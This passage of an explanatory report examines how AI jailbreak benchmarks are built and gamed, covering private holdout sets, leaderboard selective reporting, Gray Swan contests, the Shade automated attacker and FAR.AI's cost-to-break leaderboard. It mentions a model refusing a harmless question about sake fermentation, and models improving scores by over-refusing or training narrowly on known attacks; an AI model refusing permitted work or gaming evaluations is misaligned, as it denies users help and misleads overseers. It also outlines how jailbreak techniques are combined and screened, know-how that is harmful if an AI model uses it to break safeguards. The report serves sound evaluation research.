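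*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse a hidden dataset. The analyst can freely examine a training set, but only a program can access the hidden set. Whenever the analyst asks how well an idea works, the program compares the answers from the two sets. If they roughly agree, it gives the training-set answer, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they disagree, it gives the hidden-set answer with some random noise added and counts this against a fixed budget. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions, as long as the two sets disagree on only a limited number of them.

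The test used artificial data in which the right answers were random, so no method could truly be right more than 50% of the time. An analyst who reused an ordinary hidden set to choose variables got an apparent accuracy above 60%. With the guarded set, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

AILuminate's two sets of prompts would suit this method. MLCommons could tell a developer its practice score unless the official score was clearly worse. The developer would learn whether its improvements carried over to the hidden prompts, but very little else about them.

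Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a simpler rule for competitions in *The Ladder*. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. They proved that the leaderboard's error grows only slowly with the number of entries under this rule, even if entrants use earlier scores to adjust their entries.

The size of the step matters. Suppose a lab's first score is 5%, which is also its true rate, and it tries 19 more versions that are no better. With a one-point step, the chance that at least one of them lowers the published score is about 80% if their errors are independent. With a two-point step, it is about 2%. But the larger step would usually hide a real improvement from 5% to 4%, which a safety team would want to know about.

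Neither method helps if the lab can read the prompts in its server records, because they limit only what it learns from the scores.

The simplest protection is to limit the number of tests. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 AI benchmarks for 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. They rated unlimited testing by developers a serious risk to a benchmark's useful life (0.8 out of 1), and estimated that restricting on-demand testing, as AILuminate does, makes the problem 70% less likely. These figures are expert judgements, not measurements, and several of the researchers also worked on AILuminate.

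### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known case of selective testing comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models on general quality and is unrelated to Gray Swan's Arena. Users see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and choose which scores to make public. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

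They also found that the large developers received far more of the users' prompts and votes. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30%. In their experiments, adding some of this data to a model's training set improved its results on similar prompts by up to 112% in relative terms. The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed the criticism, arguing that a developer isn't treated unfairly when another chooses to submit more models.

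A test that is hard to memorise can still be easy to exploit. In this case, users kept writing new prompts, so developers had no fixed list to copy, but they could still pick whichever version happened to score best and learn what kind of reply won votes.

Safety rankings can also allow selective publication. When Gray Swan published the results of its 2025 contest, it withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at the labs' request. Google DeepMind and Amazon had models in the contest but none among the 15 named, so theirs must have been among the seven. None of the seven finished in the top eight. The labs may have had ordinary reasons for the request, since several models in the contest were not yet on sale, and the later paper names some of Google's. But if labs can decide after a test whether their models are named, the named models will tend to have better results than the full set.

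To limit selective reporting, a ranking company could require labs to agree to publication before the test and print the number of versions tested beside each score. A reader who saw that a score was the best of 20 could then allow for luck.

### Comparing a public test with a newly written twin

If a company suspects that labs have trained on a public test, it can write a new one as similar as possible and compare each model's scores on the two. A model that has really learned the skill should do about equally well on both.

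*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a held-out test set for mathematics. Many developers reported results on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. The team, mostly from Scale, had people write more than 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. They matched the two sets on number of solution steps, answer size and how often people solved the problems.

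Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones, and in several model families almost every size scored lower. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had seen some of those problems in training. Even the models with large gaps could solve many of the new problems, so they had learned some arithmetic in addition to memorizing some answers.

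The closest equivalent for a safety-related test is *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024), which created a matching version of part of TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Of the 20 models tested on both versions, some had public scores inflated by as much as 16 percentage points. TruthfulQA contains no attacks, so this result doesn't show whether jailbreak rankings are inflated by the same amount.

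MLCommons is well placed to measure such a gap for harmful requests, because AILuminate's practice and official prompts came from one pool. It expects the two sets to give broadly similar results. A much better score on the practice prompts would be good evidence that a developer's model had learned those prompts in particular. MLCommons would have to publish the comparison itself, because it doesn't let developers publish practice results under its name.

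A private set that matches a public attack collection in difficulty would be harder to make than GSM1k. People can check that two arithmetic problems are equally difficult, but an attack's difficulty depends on the model. Testers could compare the two sets on models released before the public attacks, since those models can't have trained on either set. If the older models failed equally often on both sets, and newer models failed much less often on the public set than on the private one, the newer models would probably have trained on the public attacks.

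With 1,000 attacks in each set and an ASR near 5%, a gap of less than about two points between a set and its twin could easily be due to chance. A twin also contains only unseen attacks of the same classes, so it would not reveal a weakness like Lab A's against new classes.

### Attacks that go out of date

A private set loses value even if nobody leaks it. Labs learn about the same techniques from other sources, and attackers move on to new ones. After a year or two, most models may resist nearly everything in the set, and the remaining differences in their scores may be due to chance.

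Replacing the attacks solves this but makes it hard to compare results over time. In an earlier version of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, attacks raised the share of unsafe replies by 19.8 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as a large improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions. For the three smaller models in version 1.0, attacks raised the share by about 21 points on average, close to the earlier figure.

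To keep results comparable, a company can run a few unchanged models on both the old and new sets. If those models fail twice as often on the new attacks, the new set is harder, and the company can account for this when comparing other models. Open-weight models are best for this, because nobody can alter the copies the company has saved.

Under AILuminate's rules, developers that publish scores from a retired version must state prominently that the scores are obsolete and that nobody should use them for decisions about safety.

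### Secrecy and the right to inspect

Outsiders can't check the quality of attacks they can't see. Chouldechova and colleagues found ordinary questions in a widely used set of "harmful" requests because they could read it. If a vendor had kept that set private, models might have gone on losing marks for sensible answers.

Outsiders may be unable to check how accurate a benchmark is even when the testers are open about their methods, as the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark shows. Maple and colleagues tested their automated judge against 859 replies that people had labelled. It flagged 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. These error rates can't be right for the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would report an unsafe rate of 37.9% even if every reply were safe, but the benchmark reports only 18.7% under attack. The labelled replies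 were probably harder to judge than the rest. Anyone with access to the replies could label a sample and estimate the true error rates, but MLCommons gives access only to reviewers it has authorised.

MLCommons has good reason to keep its prompts private, because they include working jailbreaks for requests about weapons and child sexual exploitation, and publishing them would help people misuse models. MLCommons keeps full records for auditors and trusted researchers, and a member organisation has already reviewed how it implemented the attacks. That is better than no review, but an outside critic would still have to persuade MLCommons to give them access.

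Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public. A company would hide the prompts, answers and scoring thresholds, but publish what the test is meant to measure and evidence that it does. They point to the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose publisher keeps live questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Whoever runs an attack ranking could similarly publish its attack classes, the number of attacks in each, how they were chosen and the judge's error rate.

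Publishing the classes of attack but keeping the attacks themselves private is probably the best general arrangement, but it has a drawback that matters more for attacks than for school examinations. Labs can use the list of classes to decide what to train on. This makes models safer if the list covers the main ways that people attack them, but if the list is narrow, labs' models will do well on the ranking and remain weak elsewhere. A company that runs a ranking could reduce this problem by publishing most of its classes and keeping a few secret until after the test.

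Governments can also run private tests. Truong and colleagues describe how NIST has long tested face recognition software on images it keeps secret, often even after the test is over. Any vendor may submit an algorithm for NIST to run, so the images never have to go to the vendor. NIST publishes detailed results, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and has no commercial interest in which vendor does best.

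The same arrangement would be harder for a closed AI model. The lab would have to give the agency a copy of the model, which is usually its most valuable secret, or run it somewhere both sides trusted. If the agency used the lab's servers instead, its attacks would leak as a private company's would. Government tests may also be harder for the public to question, since an agency can refuse to release results on security grounds. But UK AISI and CAISI, which already receive contest attacks from Gray Swan, could at least check whether a vendor's private set is fair and publish their conclusion without the attacks.

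When a company retires a private set, it can publish the harmless and moderately dangerous items so that outsiders can look for errors. It can then test later models on both the published items and a new private set. If it has matched the two for difficulty, it can see which models improve mainly on the published attacks.

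## Contests, automated attackers and cost-to-break tests

A private set stays the same between replacements, so a lab has time to adapt to it. A ranking company can avoid this by producing new attacks for every round of testing. It can hold a contest, run a program that attacks each model, or assemble attacks from known parts and work out what it costs to find one that works. CAISI sees a need for tests that keep changing, because real attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences.

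### Live contests

Gray Swan ranked 24 of the 26 models in its November 2026 contest, Hazard Hunt, by the number of breaks per message people sent. The rates ran from 0.3% to 11.4%.

The score is the number of breaks divided by the number of messages, not conversations. Someone who needs 40 messages to break a model once has a rate of 2.5%, while someone who pastes in a finished attack that works the first time has a rate of 100%. The score therefore depends on how people attacked the model as well as how hard it is to break.

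Recording only whether anyone broke a model would avoid this, but it would hardly rank the models. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that participants in Gray Swan's 2025 contest broke every agent, whichever model it ran on, though only about one chat in 25 ended in a violation. UK AISI had also jailbroken every model it had tested, according to the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

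#### Effort, skill and prize money

The quarter of Hazard Hunt's participants who broke anything averaged 133 breaks each, so a model's rank depends heavily on which models these people spent their time attacking.

Suppose two models are equally hard to break. Skilled attackers succeed with 6% of their messages on either one, and everyone else with 0.5%. If skilled attackers send 10% of the messages to the first model and 40% of the messages to the second, the attack success rate is 1.05% for the first and 2.7% for the second. Gray Swan hides the models' names, which stops participants from favouring a developer, but a participant can still notice which model is easy to break and keep attacking it.

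Prizes can encourage attackers to concentrate on weak models. In the 2025 contest, Gray Swan offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to break a model, and offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most breaks overall. The quickest way to earn either was to attack weak models. A company running a contest could pay more for breaking strong models, but that would draw its best attackers to those models and raise their attack success rates.

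Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says the pool of able attackers has shrunk as the work has become more technical. Kahn reports that the Arena's Discord chat community grew to about 15,000 people and has not shrunk since. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. If newcomers replace veterans, break rates could fall from one contest to the next without any model getting safer.

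#### Training for a contest

A lab can't memorise attacks that nobody has written yet, but it can prepare for them. Attackers reuse methods that worked before, and labs receive attacks from earlier contests. Labs can also hire the Arena's best performers for private red teaming, so a lab might practise against some of the people who will attack its model in public a month later.

This preparation seems less harmful to a ranking than training on a fixed list of attacks. People try something else when an old method stops working, and a lab that fixes what the best attackers found has removed real weaknesses. Contests are probably the hardest of these tests to train for narrowly.

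### Shade, an automated attacker

Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, draws on attack patterns from more than 1.8 million Arena attempts and adds new ones as people discover them, according to Gray Swan's *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack*. Customers can add Shade to the automated tests they run whenever they change their code.

The number of tries matters a great deal for any attacker. In a Gray Swan benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A program can make exactly the same number of attempts on every model, which isn't possible in a contest.

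Anthropic uses Shade in its system cards. According to SuperAlign, a security vendor, the repeated-attempt figures for Opus 4.6 operating a screen came from Shade. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only Anthropic had published results by number of attempts. Scores of this kind can therefore be used to compare the safety of Claude models with one another, but are of little use for comparing Claude with other labs' models.

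Even within one lab, models' safety rankings depend on the test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark but came between two older models on safety tests for coding and computer use.

#### If a lab trains against the same attacker

Suppose 50 techniques work on a model and an automated attacker uses 20 of them. The lab runs the attacker, trains the model on the attacks that succeed, and repeats this until none do. The attacker's success rate is now zero, but the other 30 techniques still work. This can happen even if the attacker writes new text every time, because it keeps using the same 20 techniques.

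The vendor can retrain the attacker on the improved model. If the attacker then finds ten of the remaining 30 techniques, the score rises again, although the model is safer than it was at the start. Retraining makes the test useful again, but the old and new scores come from different attackers.

OpenAI's GPT-Red avoids some of this by learning alongside the models it attacks. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) credits GPT-Red with a large fall in successful injections on GPT-5.6.

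Gray Swan has a similar problem with its own defences. It trains Cygnal, its product for blocking attacks on deployed agents, on "the attacks that reliably work" against leading models. If Cygnal and Shade are both trained on attacks from the Arena, Cygnal's success against Shade is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who learned elsewhere.

A vendor could reserve one version of its automated attacker for public rankings and never let customers run it. It would also have to train that version partly on different attacks, because otherwise both versions would find much the same weaknesses. Listing the labs that use the commercial version would take almost no effort.

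### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Adam Gleave runs, launched a leaderboard on 29 July 2026 that scores models by the estimated dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyberattacks.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at $58, or $24 in the cyber domain alone, and the cost of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by this method, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

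#### How FAR.AI built the attacks

The full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a catalogue of more than 60 common jailbreak techniques, which software combines into complete attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random from hundreds of millions of possibilities, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500.

The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half ask for technical information that is dangerous in itself, and half state a harmful aim openly. Trying every attack on every request with four models would take more than two million calls, so FAR.AI used three stages:

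1. It tried each attack on eight requests per domain, and kept those that worked on at least four.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 other requests from that domain, and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on 54 or more was universal.

The first stage alone comes to 240,000 calls.

#### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

An appendix gives the formula for an attacker who also screens attacks cheaply before testing them in full. In words, it is roughly

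cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in 100 is universal, and one in ten passes an eight-attempt screen. FAR.AI calculates that confirming a universal jailbreak takes 103 attempts, so each candidate that passes needs 95 more. The average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, and finding a universal jailbreak costs about 100 × 17.5 × $0.05, or $87.50. Without the screen, it would cost $515. FAR.AI also raises the cost estimate when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, because an attacker is less likely to find one of them than if they were unrelated.

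| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

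These figures are higher than the headline ones, which seem to be simple averages of FAR.AI's spending per universal jailbreak found. The two methods give different results for Grok 4.5, whose cyber safeguards are the cheapest to break in the headline figures but the most expensive of the four broken domains in the table. That could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies. But the order of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

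#### What "over $14,200" means

The $14,200 figure depends on the size of the test. If 1,500 attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 500 such attacks would work. An attacker would then expect to need at least 500 attempts, and FAR.AI bases the figure on the price of making them. If it had tried 3,000 attacks and all had failed, the figure would have roughly doubled for the same model. Fable 5 and Sol share a score because neither broke, so the test can't be used to tell which is stronger.

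The bound also covers only attacks of the same kind as those tested. Willison (2026), writing about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed, warned that this didn't guarantee a more sophisticated attack would fail. FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, as Gleave explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. According to the episode's notes, a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. FAR.AI's test is closer to a very large static test than to the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used, although FAR.AI can draw a new set of combinations at any time.

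#### The odd result in biology

In biology, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look as strong as the leaders, but they look far weaker in every other domain. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers started with biological safeguards, and that the line between safe and dangerous requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry.

The judge's errors may be part of the explanation. FAR.AI used a small OpenAI model to check whether each reply complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough harmful detail. On 600 replies labelled by FAR.AI staff, the judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% bar. This explanation is uncertain because the judge may catch more of the best jailbreaks, whose replies are fuller. FAR.AI accepts that it may have missed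 some jailbreaks but says the errors don't affect comparisons between models.

According to the launch post, the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information from every domain. This is hard to reconcile with the table unless the attack was not universal in biology.

Other tests support the finding that Grok 4.5 is weak. It came last in rankings by PromptArmor and F5 Labs, the research team of a security company. F5 Labs gave it a score of 45.2, compared with 70.3 for its predecessor, Grok 4.3 (higher is better).

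#### How a lab could train for it

A lab that knows the techniques can generate millions of combinations and train on them. FAR.AI makes this easier by giving frontier companies an unredacted report before publication, partly to help them improve their security. It also advises developers to turn known jailbreaks into templates for future tests.

A lab could also raise its score by raising its prices, without changing its safeguards. The formula includes the price per attempt, so if SpaceXAI doubled what it charges for Grok, Grok's cost to break would double. A general fall in prices would make every model look weaker. Reporting the expected number of attempts beside the dollar figure would solve this.

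A model could also do better by refusing more, because all 360 requests are harmful and the test doesn't penalize turning away innocent users. Gleave says he once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the service treated it as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model.

### Can a lab cheat a minimum standard by training for it?

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the ranking. The standard sets out the attacks a leading model should withstand, and at least one developer already blocks each kind in a product. A model that fails lacks safeguards its competitors have, but FAR.AI does not treat a pass as proof of security.

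Publishing the standard is meant to encourage labs to train for it. Lab A, the invented lab that trained on a collection and barely improved against new classes of attack, would pass a floor made of known classes. That result would be accurate, because passing means only that a model resists those attacks, and Lab A's model does as a result of its training. Lab A's first place in a ranking was misleading because readers took it to mean that its model was safer than Lab B's in general.

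FAR.AI's leaderboard is both a minimum standard and a ranking. If every model passes and ties, it has succeeded as a standard but is no longer useful as a ranking. As more labs train for the standard, more of them will reach "over $14,200", and buyers will learn less from the ranking even as users become safer.

A floor still has weaknesses. A lab might learn to block the particular 1,500 combinations, though FAR.AI could easily catch this by drawing new ones. The 75% threshold is a more serious weakness, because someone who wants one dangerous answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak. An attack counts as universal if it works on 54 of a domain's 72 requests but not if it works on 53, so a lab could pass with a model that still answers most of them.

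The other danger is that people treat a pass as a certificate. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Officials may want one, since *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge or compare such safeguards. A purchasing rule would give labs a strong reason to meet the standard but little reason to go beyond it. FAR.AI says it held some attacks back. If it tested passing models on those and published the results, buyers could see which labs had done more than the minimum.

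### Choosing between the methods

| | Live contest | Automated attacker | Cost to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | People can invent new classes | New attacks, mostly within its repertoire | New combinations of known techniques |
| Comparability over time | Poor, because the people change | Good until the vendor updates the attacker | Good if techniques, judge and prices stay fixed |
| Expense | High, with prizes of $171,800 and $300,000 in two Gray Swan contests | Mostly computing, once somebody has built it | Computing, plus experts to write and review requests |
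| Openness to checking | Nobody can rerun it | Only people with access can rerun it | Published method, with full details on request for some |

Updating a test's attacks keeps it current but makes scores from different months harder to compare. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gives monthly scores, and between two editions in 2026 several previously ranked models lost ten to eighteen points. One of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models fell from 92.4 to 77.6. Anyone can download that model, and its parameters don't change, so the test had probably become harder. A reader who followed only the newest models might have concluded that developers were getting worse at safety.

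Contest organisers could deal with this much as the owner of a private set can, by entering the same saved open-weight models in every contest, under new false names each time. Attackers would then spend some of their time on old models, which is a real drawback now that skilled attackers are scarce.

FAR.AI's method is the easiest to check because FAR.AI publishes its formula and its judge's error rates, and researchers can apply for the full version. Labs can apply too, so some of that openness also makes training easier. Shade is harder to check because outsiders depend on what Gray Swan and its customers publish. A summary of Anthropic's Mythos Preview tests, titled *Gray Swan*, reports that the two companies together found and corrected grading errors in a separate Gray Swan benchmark. The corrections may well have been right, but Anthropic helped make them while its own model was being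 tested.

A contest is worth its cost for a company choosing among the strongest models, since those models already resist most known attack techniques. FAR.AI's test is a cheaper and clearer way to find out whether a new release has fallen behind its competitors. Shade is most useful to a developer comparing versions of its own model, as long as the developer doesn't train on the version of Shade used for scoring.
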